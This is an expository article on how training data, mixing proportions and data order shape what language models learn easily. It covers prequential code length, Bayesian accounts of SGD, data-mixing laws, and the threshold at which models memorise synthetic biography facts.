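# How training data shape what a language model finds easy to learn

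## What inductive bias means for a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, and punctuation marks) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers train the network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to the tokens that real text contains. The network learns vocabulary and facts from the training text. That text also affects how quickly the network learns patterns from later text and which rule it adopts when several fit the same examples. Researchers call such preferences inductive biases.

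### Prediction, loss and code length

A token's loss, the penalty used in training, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, one with probability 1/4 has a loss of two, and one with probability 1/1,000 has a loss of about ten. The average loss over a body of text is the cross-entropy. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), or one of its variants, lowers this average by taking a small batch of text, computing how the loss would respond to a change in each weight, and moving all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

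Logarithms turn products into sums, so the losses of a document's tokens add up to the negative log probability of the whole document. That total is almost exactly the size of the file a compressor could produce from the document using the model's probabilities. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes the method, arithmetic coding, which gives more probable sequences shorter codes. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the code's length at no more than two bits above the summed loss. On average, that length is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce, plus a surplus that training reduces by bringing the model's probabilities closer to the true ones.

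*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that decompressing the file also requires the model, so strictly the bits that store its weights should be counted too. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid this problem by using prequential coding, an older scheme in which the weights never have to be sent. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of a model. The sender uses its copy to encode the label of the first example, the receiver decodes the label, and both train their copies on that example in exactly the same way before moving on to the next.

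The total length of such a message is the sum of the model's losses on each example just before training on it. The later the model picks up a pattern, the more that pattern adds to the sum. Donoway and colleagues subtract the loss that the finished model would still incur on the same number of fresh examples. The remainder, called the excess description length, measures how many bits went into learning something general. It is zero on average for random labels, because learning them doesn't help predict the next one. It also varies with the training algorithm and the order of the examples, so how easy something is to learn depends on both the learner and the data.

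### The stages of training

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, which is next-token prediction on general text. Some researchers add a short stage before it, called pre-pretraining, that uses formal or synthetic data. Midtraining continues next-token prediction on selected documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, preference training on judgements about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score well.

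Supervised fine-tuning still uses the loss described above, and the code-length interpretation still holds for it. That interpretation does not apply directly to preference training and reinforcement learning, because they optimize for a preference or a reward and have no fixed text to compress. Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

### Where a bias comes from

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. No finite set of examples determines on its own how a learner should generalise. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Two learners told that "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string might propose different new strings that both fit the evidence. One might propose "3,4 -> 5", having taken the string to be about the number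 line, while the other proposes "3,4 -> 3", which shares more characters with the original.

Textbooks often define inductive bias as everything other than the data that influences the solution. For a model trained in several stages, what counts as data depends on the stage. When fine-tuning begins, the fine-tuning examples are the data, and all of pretraining counts as bias. The pretraining text can then affect the solution only through the weights. The rest of the bias comes from the architecture (the wiring of the network) and the optimiser (the procedure that turns losses into weight changes), which were both in place before pretraining began.

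In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much each source matters. They trained 430 models of four architectures with meta-learning, which searches for starting weights from which a network can learn any task in a given family in very few steps. In one family, the network had to infer a concept, such as "red and large", from five labelled objects. With random starting weights, accuracy after 200 training steps was between 64 and 73 per cent, depending on the architecture and input format. With meta-learned weights, accuracy after a single step was between 82 and 86 per cent for every architecture and input format, so most of the difference between architectures had disappeared.

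The gap between the architectures returned when the new tasks were unlike the old ones. When meta-training used only handwriting from ancient alphabets instead of the full set, the accuracy of a convolutional network, whose wiring suits images, fell from 95 to 90 per cent on unseen alphabets. The accuracy of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, fell from 90 to 55 per cent. The experiment shows how much bias starting weights can hold, but not how much ordinary text puts there, because meta-learning selects weights for how well they learn, whereas pretraining selects them for how well they predict, and any effect on later learning is a by-product.

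The architecture's contribution to inductive bias can be measured in language models too. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small transformers with different nonlinearities, the simple functions that a network applies to numbers as they pass through its layers. Nonlinearities tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code, while those tuned on language transferred well to code and matched the standard ones on mathematics. Only 128 numbers carried the specialisation from one model to the next. Those numbers came from training on a dataset, so this architectural bias partly reflects earlier data.

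### Measuring what is easy

The simplest measure of ease is the loss that a model reaches after a fixed number of tokens. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained copies of one model on different artificial languages, then trained every copy on the same Wikipedia text and compared their perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. Perplexities are comparable only on the same test text, so a lower perplexity in English than in Basque would not prove that English is easier.

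One can also fix the target score and count the examples needed to reach it. Bencomo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with meta-learned starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed about 20,000. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) add an early stage of abstract data and measure its effect both ways. They hold the amount of ordinary text fixed and compare performance, then cut the ordinary text until the model only just matches one trained without the early stage.

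A good score does not show which rule a model has learned. A test can show this only if two rules fit the training examples equally well but give different answers on the test examples. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 such tasks for RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by predicting hidden words instead of next ones. In one task, every training sentence with label 1 has a main verb in "-ing" and has "the" somewhere before "a". In the test sentences, the two features predict opposite labels. A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammatical rule (the verb form), and −1 means it always followed the surface rule (the word order).

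Models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly adopted the surface rule. The public version of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, leaned towards the grammatical rule but still adopted the surface rule much of the time. Yet nearly all the models could learn the grammatical rule when no surface rule competed with it, most of them after very little pretraining. A model can therefore score well on a rule when learning it alone and still choose a different rule when the two compete.

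Warstadt and colleagues also measured how much counterevidence it takes to overturn the preference. They replaced a small share of the training examples with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule when this share rose from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched when it rose from 0.3 to 1 per cent, and those pretrained on one million words never switched completely.

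### Two rules and Bayes' rule

Probability theory has a standard account of how a prior preference and new evidence combine. For two rules A and B, Bayes' rule reads:

odds of A to B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under A ÷ probability of the data under B)

Suppose that earlier data have made rule A nine times as probable as rule B. The model then sees a thousand examples, each equally probable under both rules. Each example multiplies the odds of A over B by 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. The next example has probability 0.01 under A and 0.9 under B, which multiplies the odds by 1/90 and changes them to 1 to 10. Only this last example changes the odds, because it is the only one on which the rules disagree.

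Code lengths give the same result. Odds of 9 to 1 for A are a lead of 3.2 bits. The decisive example takes 6.6 bits to encode under A and 0.15 under B, so A loses 6.5 bits and ends 3.3 bits behind. If the earlier data had put the odds at 900 to 1, A would still have been ahead at 10 to 1 after this example, and it would have taken a second such example to put B ahead.

This result depends on A and B giving the thousand examples the same probability. If A gave each one 0.90 and B gave each one 0.91, the differences would compound to a factor of more than 60,000 in favour of B, erasing the old preference before the decisive example arrived. A single example can also decide among many more than two rules. Donoway and colleagues point out that if a learner considers 1,024 rules equally probable, an example that only one of them fits removes ten bits of uncertainty, even if the label is just yes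 or no. They suggest this as one reason why a little fine-tuning sometimes brings out an ability the model already had, but they call the calculation a conceptual illustration, not a description of real networks.

Work on fine-tuned language models has found a similar division between prior and evidence. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that, in earlier research, a feature's influence on a model's decisions was predicted by how easily the feature could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it. The paper tests whether this also holds for reinforcement learning and, as its title indicates, finds a bias towards more extractable features there too.

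### Where the Bayesian picture is doubtful

Gradient descent adjusts weights without explicitly assigning probabilities to rules, so whether the result resembles Bayes' rule has to be tested by experiment. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers some of the best evidence that it can. In one setting, a small transformer predicts draws of balls from a fixed collection of urns. It can memorise the urns, or it can follow a general rule that estimates any urn's contents from the draws so far. The general rule is simpler, but memorising predicts the training sequences slightly better.

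Wurgaft and colleagues wrote a formula for the odds between these strategies, with a prior that favours the simpler one, and fitted its three free parameters. The formula predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including a late drift from the general rule to memorisation when the collection of urns was not too large. The drift occurs because small differences compound, as in the example above.

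However, the fitted formula departs from Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the evidence for the better predictor grows in proportion to the number of examples N. In the fitted formula it grows as N^(1−α), where α is a positive constant, so each new example moves the odds less than the last. The study also covers only settings with two serious candidate strategies, and it models behaviour only on the kinds of sequence that the transformers saw in training. Its prior is a general preference for simplicity and does not reflect earlier text.

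In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) typically trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on one training set, each from different random starting weights, and counted how often the copies produced each possible labelling of the test set. These frequencies closely matched the Bayesian probabilities of the labellings. Smaller discrepancies remained, and they varied with settings such as the batch size and the choice of optimiser. The networks were small classifiers of images and film reviews, and none was a transformer. The experiment doesn't show whether the match holds when the starting weights come from training on trillions of tokens of text.

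Theoretical papers disagree about whether SGD approximates Bayesian inference at the level of individual weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) argues that SGD with a constant learning rate can be tuned to do so. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a case in which SGD settles on a vanishingly small subset of the possible weights, while the Bayesian posterior covers all of them, and concludes that the approximation is likely to fail. This need not contradict Mingard and colleagues, who compared functions rather than weights, because many different weight settings compute the same function.

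The RoBERTa results give a more practical reason to doubt that training follows Bayes' rule. A share of 0.1 per cent meant ten examples in 10,000. Ten examples as telling as the decisive one above would multiply the odds by 90 to the tenth power, a number with 20 digits, yet the models with a billion words of pretraining still mostly kept to the surface rule. Either their prior preference for that rule was extremely strong or, more plausibly, a few rare examples shift a model much less under gradient training than they would under Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule also gives the same odds in whatever order independent examples arrive, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Calculating the odds is therefore a good way to predict which way data will push a model, but a poor way to estimate how many examples that will take.

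### Why the evidence comes from small models

Public models that generalise differently usually differ in architecture, size, optimiser and length of training as well as in training data, and any of these could explain the result. To show that the data are responsible, an experimenter has to train models that differ only in their training data, and repeat each run with several random seeds because runs on identical data also vary a little.

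Earlier work on BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, lacked such a comparison. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020) fine-tuned BERT on ambiguous examples and found that it generalised by sentence structure in three of four experiments. The paper concludes that BERT "likely" acquired this bias from raw text, and the caution is appropriate because the evidence comes from the behaviour of a finished model. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models of their own on one million to one billion words. Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the amount of text. They chose smaller networks for the smaller datasets to prevent overfitting, and the model with the clearest grammatical bias was the public one, which was trained on more text but also on text from other sources.

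Changing the training data can change several things at once. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky therefore gave their artificial languages the same vocabulary distribution, matched the distances between paired symbols in the two main ones, and included a language of random tokens as a baseline. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within their best abstract sequences, which kept the token frequencies but destroyed the structure. The benefit disappeared, so it must have come from the structure.

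Each such control requires training another model from scratch. Warstadt and colleagues completed 3,471 fine-tuning runs, but for lack of resources they pretrained only ten candidate models at a billion words, compared with 25 at each smaller size. Jiang and colleagues ran their diagnostic tests on two-layer transformers, partly so that they could repeat each test with ten seeds. Their largest experiments went up to 1.3 billion parameters and 10.5 billion tokens, whereas commercial models are routinely trained on trillions of tokens. Questions about fine-tuning data take less compute to answer, because all the runs can start from one large pretrained model, but the answers then apply to that model, with whatever biases its pretraining left.

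Results from small models may not carry over unchanged to larger ones, because the bias can depend on model size. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the layers of their transformers, the fitted penalty on complex strategies fell, and the wider models switched to memorising under conditions where the narrower ones still followed the general rule.

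## How mixing proportions decide what gets learned

Pretraining text comes from sources such as web pages, books, code and encyclopaedias, and developers decide how many tokens to take from each. The sources and their proportions make up the training mixture, and one source's share of the tokens is its mixing ratio. These shares can be very uneven. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that more than 95 per cent of the pretraining tokens for OLMo 2, a family of open models, came from the web and less than 0.1 per cent from Wikipedia. Because a compute budget limits the total number of tokens, taking more from one source means taking fewer from the others.

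### Searching for a mixture with small models

Training a full-size model on every candidate mixture would take far too much compute. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), developers usually train a small proxy model several times instead, each time on a different mixture, and record its validation loss, which is the loss on text held back from training. They then fit a predictor of the loss from the proportions, use it to search thousands of untried mixtures with very little compute, and train the large model on the one with the lowest predicted loss. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) follows this method, using regression as the predictor and training the final model with orders of magnitude more compute than the proxies.

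Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Aioli* that existing methods for choosing mixing proportions all minimise average loss under an assumed mixing law, which describes how loss depends on the proportions. The methods assume different laws, and *Aioli* found that they often set the parameters inaccurately, which would explain why their results are inconsistent.

### Formulas for the loss

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found a formula that works for a fixed model size and a fixed amount of training. If a mixture contains n domains (types of source, such as code or books), the validation loss on domain i is

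Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₙrₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the proportions of the domains, which add up to 1. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss on domain i that no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ scales the rest. Each tᵢⱼ measures how training text from domain j affects the loss on domain i, and is negative if the text lowers that loss and positive if it raises it. Fitting the formula to the proxy runs gives c, k and t.

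Suppose c is 1, k is 2, and only the domain's own text affects the loss, with t equal to −2. The loss is then 2.21 at a proportion of 0.25, 1.74 at 0.5, and 1.45 at 0.75. Each additional quarter of the mixture reduces the part of the loss above c by 39 per cent.

Scaling laws, the formulas that predict loss from model size or the amount of data, are usually power laws. Ye and colleagues rejected that form for mixing proportions because it gives an infinite loss when a domain's share of the training data is zero. In practice, a model that has seen no text from a domain still predicts its text moderately well because of what it learned from other domains.

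To test the formula, they trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages, fitted the formula to 24 of them and predicted the losses for the other eight. The mean absolute error was 0.037 for code and below 0.01 for books and web pages. Always guessing the midpoint of the range of losses in the fitting runs would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10. In a separate experiment with five broad domains, the fitted t values showed that most domains barely affected one another, but dialogue helped with internet text, and code and mathematics made prose harder to predict.

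The formula does not include model size or training time, so Ye and colleagues combined it with ordinary scaling laws for both. They used small runs to choose a mixture for a model with one billion parameters (weights) and 100 billion training tokens. That model performed about as well as one trained on the default mixture for 48 per cent more steps. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that the search trains small proxy models on 20 mixtures at each of four sizes, and that it uses about a hundred times as much compute as *Chameleon*'s own method, which trains a single proxy.

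Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, included training time in the formula from the start. For each domain, their law reads

L = (A / r^α) × (B / s^β + C)

where r is the domain's proportion, s is the number of training steps, and A, B, C, α and β are five numbers fitted separately for that domain. The bracket describes how loss falls as training goes on, and the factor in front scales the whole curve down as the domain's share rises. Doubling the share divides the loss by 2^α at every point in training. Unlike the exponential law, this formula gives the loss on a domain from that domain's share alone. It therefore needs far fewer coefficients, but it cannot represent dialogue helping with internet text. It also gives the infinite loss at zero that Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid, and Ge and colleagues do not guarantee it outside the range they tested, which ran from 0.07 to 73 per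 cent of the mixture.

Ge and colleagues report that the law predicted final losses with a mean relative error below 0.2 per cent. They had already fitted the law to earlier points on the same loss curves, so this is weak evidence about new mixtures. A harder test used two mixtures that were left out of the fit. On the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, the law explained 97 per cent of the variation in loss on average and 79 per cent in the worst domain. Much of that variation is the fall in loss during training, which any reasonable curve would capture. In a more practical test, a one-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture chosen using the law did better on question answering than one trained on the original proportions, and about as well as one trained on the RegMix mixture.

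### Skills that compete for capacity

These formulas fit the data but don't explain why one domain's share affects the loss on another. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) derive such effects from a few assumptions about skills. They assume that skill frequencies within each domain follow a power law, so a few skills come up very often and many others come up rarely. They also assume that all domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar, logic and arithmetic, and that each rare skill belongs to only one domain.

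A model has room for a limited number of skills. In the theory, it learns all the shared ones, and training divides the remaining room among each domain's rare skills to minimize the average loss. If the model learns a domain's skills down to rank x, the skills beyond that rank contribute a loss of c / x^b, where c and b are constants for that domain. When code makes up more of the mixture, learning rare coding skills lowers the average loss more, so the model learns more of them and has less room for rare skills from books. The loss on books therefore depends on how much code is in the mixture, even though the two domains share no rare skills.

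This first version leads to a false conclusion. Training minimises a weighted sum of the domain losses, with the proportions as weights. If the developer's goal is another weighted sum of the same losses, the best training mixture is always the one whose proportions match the goal, yet in experiments the best mixture often differs from the target. Dai and Zheng therefore add a term for skills that the model has room for but has practised too little. The loss on each domain becomes

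L ≈ c / x^b + A / (D × r)^a + E

where D is the total number of training tokens, r is the domain's proportion, E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset are, and A and a describe how hard the domain is to learn. The rank x depends on the proportions of all the domains. The new term moves the best mixture towards harder domains, because they gain more from extra examples.

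Dai and Zheng compared the theory with earlier laws on 64 one-billion-parameter models that Liu and colleagues had trained on random mixtures of 17 domains. They fitted each law to some of the models and used it to predict the losses of the rest. One of the earlier laws was the additive law from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, which has separate terms for the effects of model size, token count and proportions.

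| Law | Fitted numbers for 17 domains | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive law | 595 | 2.2% | 0.052 |
| Exponential law of Ye and colleagues | 323 | 7.0% | 0.059 |
| Law of Ge and colleagues | 34 | 3.0% | 0.144 |
| Regression of Liu and colleagues | 289 | 6.5% | 0.136 |
| Dai and Zheng, capacity only | 51 | 2.1% | 0.051 |
| Dai and Zheng, capacity and practice | 85 | 1.5% | 0.034 |

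The full theory has the smallest error on both measures and uses 85 fitted numbers, while the older law that comes closest uses 595. The ranking of the older laws is less certain, because it depends on the error measure and because Dai and Zheng did all the fitting themselves. The exponential law, for example, has the largest relative error but less than half the absolute error of the Ge law. Their theorem covers linear regression, which is much simpler than a transformer. The assumption that domains share no rare skills is clearly false for real text, although in simulations the predictions stayed accurate when 40 per cent of the rare skills overlapped.

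### Biographies mixed with web text

In this theory, a model learns a rare skill only if doing so lowers the loss more than using the same capacity for something else. This threshold is hard to see in ordinary text because the skills in it vary so much in frequency. As a domain's proportion rises, the model learns a few more of its skills at a time, so the loss falls smoothly. Gu and colleagues made the threshold visible by building a dataset in which every fact was equally common.

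The dataset consists of short biographies of invented people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all drawn at random, so a model cannot work out one from another. Each time a biography is used in training, its five sentences appear in a new order, and each uses one of five wordings. To test a model, the researchers give it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and count the answer as correct only if it matches exactly. Random guessing scores about 0.4 per cent.

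They mixed the biographies with web text, mostly from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They then trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on these mixtures, using the architecture of Pythia, a family of research models. In the main experiment, they trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, using a mixture that contained 320,000 biographies. The accuracies below are averages over three random seeds.

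| Mixing ratio of biographies | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

The model did no better than guessing when the proportion of biographies in its training text was 0.2 or lower. Accuracy rose about seventyfold as the proportion increased from 0.25 to 0.45. The change was even sharper in models with 410 million parameters trained with 1.28 million biographies, where accuracy rose from near zero at a proportion of 0.3 to about 80 per cent at 0.4.

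Model size had a similar threshold. At a fixed mixing ratio, accuracy stayed near zero as the models grew and then rose quickly to more than 60 per cent. At higher ratios, this rise happened in smaller models. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed the same pattern when the ratio changed, in shorter runs with 20,000 and 10,000 biographies.

The small models had enough capacity to store the biographies. The random choices in each biography contain about 46 bits of information, so 320,000 biographies contain roughly 15 million bits. Earlier work cited by Gu and colleagues found that models store about two bits per parameter, so a 70-million-parameter model could store about 140 million bits. In that work, models were trained on biographies alone, and the amount they stored grew in proportion to their size, with no threshold.

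Gu and colleagues tested whether the models needed more repetition by training them for longer at a ratio of 0.2, but accuracy stayed near zero. The 70-million-parameter model trained 16 times as long, for about 3,000 exposures to each biography, and the 410-million-parameter model trained four times as long, for about 200. At high ratios, halving the share of biographies roughly doubled the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy. Below a ratio of about 0.4, the number of steps rose much faster, and at 0.25 it was more than twice what even an exponential curve predicted.

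The validation loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so the threshold is not an artefact of exact-match scoring. The threshold applies to learning procedures as well as memorising facts. When the researchers added worked examples of calculating the slope of a line, accuracy on new slope questions jumped in the same way. A model that reached 60 per cent accuracy had seen fewer than 5 per cent of the possible questions, so it must have learned the procedure.

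### Where the threshold comes from

Gu and colleagues explain these results with a model of how training uses limited capacity. They treat a fully trained network as a store of M bits, filled in whatever way minimizes its average loss on the mixture. The threshold follows from comparing how much one more bit would lower that loss if used for biographies or for web text.

Suppose a fact has eight equally likely answers. A model that has not learned the fact has a loss of three bits each time the answer comes up. Storing the fact takes three bits of capacity and removes that loss. If the fact makes up a fraction p of the biography data, and biographies make up a fraction r of the mixture, the fact comes up with frequency r × p. Storing it therefore lowers the average loss by 3 × r × p, or r × p per bit of capacity. A fact with a thousand equally likely answers would take about ten bits to store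 and save about ten bits each time, so the reduction per bit of capacity would be the same.

If a model trains only on biographies, each bit it stores is equally useful until the model has stored all the facts. In this case, knowledge grows in proportion to capacity, as the earlier work found.

Web text gives diminishing returns, because the first bits go to very common patterns and later ones to rarer patterns. Gu and colleagues assume that web loss follows the usual power law, C + A / M^α, where C, A and α are constants. The next bit of capacity then lowers web loss by α × A / M^(α+1). Web text makes up only 1 − r of the mixture, so it is worth storing biographies only if

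r × p > (1 − r) × α × A / M^(α+1)

Suppose each fact makes up one millionth of the biography data, and at the current model size one more bit of capacity would lower web loss by 0.375 millionths of a bit. At a mixing ratio of 0.2, a bit of capacity used for facts lowers the average loss by 0.2 millionths, while a bit used for web text lowers it by 0.8 × 0.375, or 0.3 millionths, so all the capacity goes to web text. At a ratio of 0.3, a bit used for facts lowers the loss by 0.3 millionths and a bit used for web text by about 0.26, so some capacity moves to the facts. The switch happens at a ratio of about 0.27, and it happens for all the facts at once because they are equally common.

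As a model uses more of its capacity for facts, it loses increasingly useful web patterns, until a bit of capacity is equally useful for either. Slightly raising the ratio of facts in the training mix shifts that balance point, so the model can store more facts. This is consistent with the results for the 70-million-parameter models, where accuracy rises steadily once the ratio passes the threshold.

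The inequality also explains why repetition did not help. It depends on how frequent a fact is in the training data, not on how many times the model has seen it, and longer training increases the amounts of web text and biographies by the same factor.

For small values of r, the paper rearranges the inequality into three power laws, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

- smallest model that learns the facts: M ∝ (1 / (r × p))^(1/(α+1))
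- lowest mixing ratio at which a given model learns them: r ∝ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))
- lowest frequency in the whole mixture at which a model learns a single fact: f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the web loss of models of different sizes, which makes the exponent in the last law 1.283. A model ten times as large should therefore learn facts about 19 times as rare (10^1.283). If a model with 100 million parameters learns a fact only when it appears at least once per million tokens, a model with one billion parameters should learn a fact that appears only once per 19 million.

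To check the exponent, they gave different groups of biographies different frequencies, set the mixing ratio to 0.01, and found the frequency at which each model's accuracy fell below 80 per cent. The measured exponent was 1.152, which gives a factor of 14 for a tenfold increase in model size, rather than the predicted 19. The prediction was reasonably close, given that it was based only on web loss.

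The pattern also appears in released models. Gu and colleagues tested Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 on 14,000 questions about facts of varying popularity. They used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears online. Within each family, the popularity a fact needed for a model to know it generally fell as model size increased, roughly following a power law. The relation is too loose for precise estimates. When the researchers used it to estimate GPT-4's size from its answers, the 95 per cent interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

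The theory describes the best possible use of capacity but does not show that gradient descent finds it. In a finite training run, a fact that a model learns extremely slowly looks the same as one it will never learn. The match between the exponents supports the capacity explanation, but slow optimisation may account for part of the effect. The theory also assumes that every fact has one answer in the data, so it does not cover conflicting claims.

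### Raising the frequency of each fact

The threshold depends on how often each fact appears, so there may be ways to teach more facts without increasing their source's share of the mixture.

One way to help a model learn more biographies is to discard some of them. If a model sees half as many biographies at the same mixing ratio, each one appears twice as often. Gu and colleagues tested this on a 410-million-parameter model with a mixing ratio of 0.2. With all 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was 0.4 per cent. With a random quarter of them it was 23.5 per cent, with half it was 37.5 per cent, and with 56 per cent it was 39.8 per cent. With 62.5 per cent of them, accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent, because each biography was again too rare. These scores appear to count the discarded people as misses. If so, the model trained on a quarter of the biographies knew almost all of the ones it saw.

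Raising the mixing ratio worked less well. At a ratio of 0.3 with the full set, accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero, and the average score on five general language tests fell by about two points.

The other remedy, compact rephrasing, keeps all the facts but states them in fewer tokens. The researchers tested it by further training an existing 410-million-parameter model on the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies, with a mixing ratio of 0.1. They added short entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation, and made fewer passes over the data to keep the token count constant. When the entries amounted to 10 per cent of the original biography tokens, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30 per cent, each fact appeared three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. Adding the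 entries to the mixture hardly changed scores on the general tests. Discarding half of the Wikipedia biographies also quadrupled the number of facts learned.

The Wikipedia test covered only birth dates, which the short entries contain. It therefore shows that a model can learn a fact from a compressed entry and produce it in an ordinary sentence, but not that the model learned more of the rest of each biography. The model may even have learned less of the rest, because the full paragraphs appeared less often.

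### What small proxy models miss

Proxy searches usually rely on the assumption that the better of two mixtures for a small model is also better for a large one. According to the survey, this is the core assumption of RegMix, and the additive law implies it too. Gu and colleagues' results show how it can fail. Their 70-million-parameter model scored 0.4 per cent on biographies at ratios of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, so a developer using it as a proxy would have no reason to prefer one of these ratios over another. A larger model trained on the same mixtures might learn most of the biographies at one ratio and none at a lower one. Biographies also displace web text without helping the small model, so the search could do more harm by leading the developer to remove data that the large model could have used.

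Better curve fitting on the same proxy runs would not solve this. In both the exponential law and the Ge law, a domain's own text lowers its loss fastest when its share is smallest. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the first 20 per cent of biographies had almost no effect, and the improvement came later. Neither formula can produce that shape. They fit ordinary domains because these mix facts and skills of many frequencies, and Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible there. An individual fact still has a threshold, even when its domain's curve is smooth.

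Dai and Zheng's theory allows the best mixture to change with scale. They fitted it to 200-million-parameter models trained on 8 billion tokens, then calculated one mixture for that scale and another for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. The second mixture gave a lower loss than the first at the larger scale. In another test, they used only 122-million-parameter models to choose a mixture for a one-billion-parameter model. It matched the loss of a mixture chosen with an additive law that had been fitted to data including models of the target size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also includes model capacity in its formula, and reports better benchmark scores than earlier methods for models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which about 1.2 billion are active for any one token. These laws predict gradual changes in domain loss, and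 none of these results show whether they can predict the sudden learning of a particular set of facts.

### What average loss leaves out

A mixture search finds proportions that give a low average loss, but models with the same average loss can differ greatly in what they know. In the subsampling experiment, the model trained on half of the biographies and the one trained on 62.5 per cent of them had the same validation loss on web text, 2.688, and their average scores on the general tests differed by 0.3 points. But the model trained on half of the biographies answered 37.5 per cent of the biography questions correctly, and the other answered 1.2 per cent correctly. A separate validation set of biographies would have revealed the difference, but a developer would have had to think of making one.

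Loss is an even weaker guide to behaviour because, as the RoBERTa experiments showed, you can't always tell from a good score which rule a model has adopted. The mixing laws predict loss on the domains in the training mixture. Dai and Zheng leave other domains and practical tasks to future work, and none of the laws has a term for how a model acts when someone asks it for advice or gives it a false premise.

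The mixing ratio of a source is also a poor guide to its influence. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers made up less than 0.01 per cent of the training tokens. A 70-million-parameter model still reached 60 per cent accuracy on new lists after fewer than 3,500 different examples. Models of the same size learned nothing from biographies that made up 20 per cent of their training text. There were 320,000 biographies, so each had only about 0.00006 per cent of the tokens. The number lists all taught one short procedure, which could therefore have had up to 160 times as much text as each biography. This makes it less surprising that synthetic documents making up about 1 per cent of the data can change a model's behaviour if they all teach the same thing.

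## Abstract data before language, and the order of training data

The mixing laws describe mixtures whose proportions stay fixed throughout training. A developer can also choose when each kind of text appears, for example by sorting the data by difficulty or by holding back documents about desired behaviour until late in pretraining. The most extreme tests of timing begin with data that have no natural-language meaning. A model trained only on strings of brackets has learned no English words or facts. If it then learns English faster than a model with no earlier training, the training on brackets must have left its weights in a better state for learning.

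### Training on brackets first

The basic experiment compares two copies of a network with random starting weights. The researcher trains one copy on a formal language (a set of strings defined by exact rules), then trains both copies on the same natural text. The formal language has its own small vocabulary, so before the second stage the researcher has to replace the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Most of what carries over is therefore in the rest of the network.

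Papadimitriou and Jurafsky used this method in *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020) and applied it to brackets in 2023. In their nested language, a closing bracket always matches the most recent bracket still open, as in `([{}])`. In their crossing language, every bracket must still close, but in any order, so `([{])}` is also valid.

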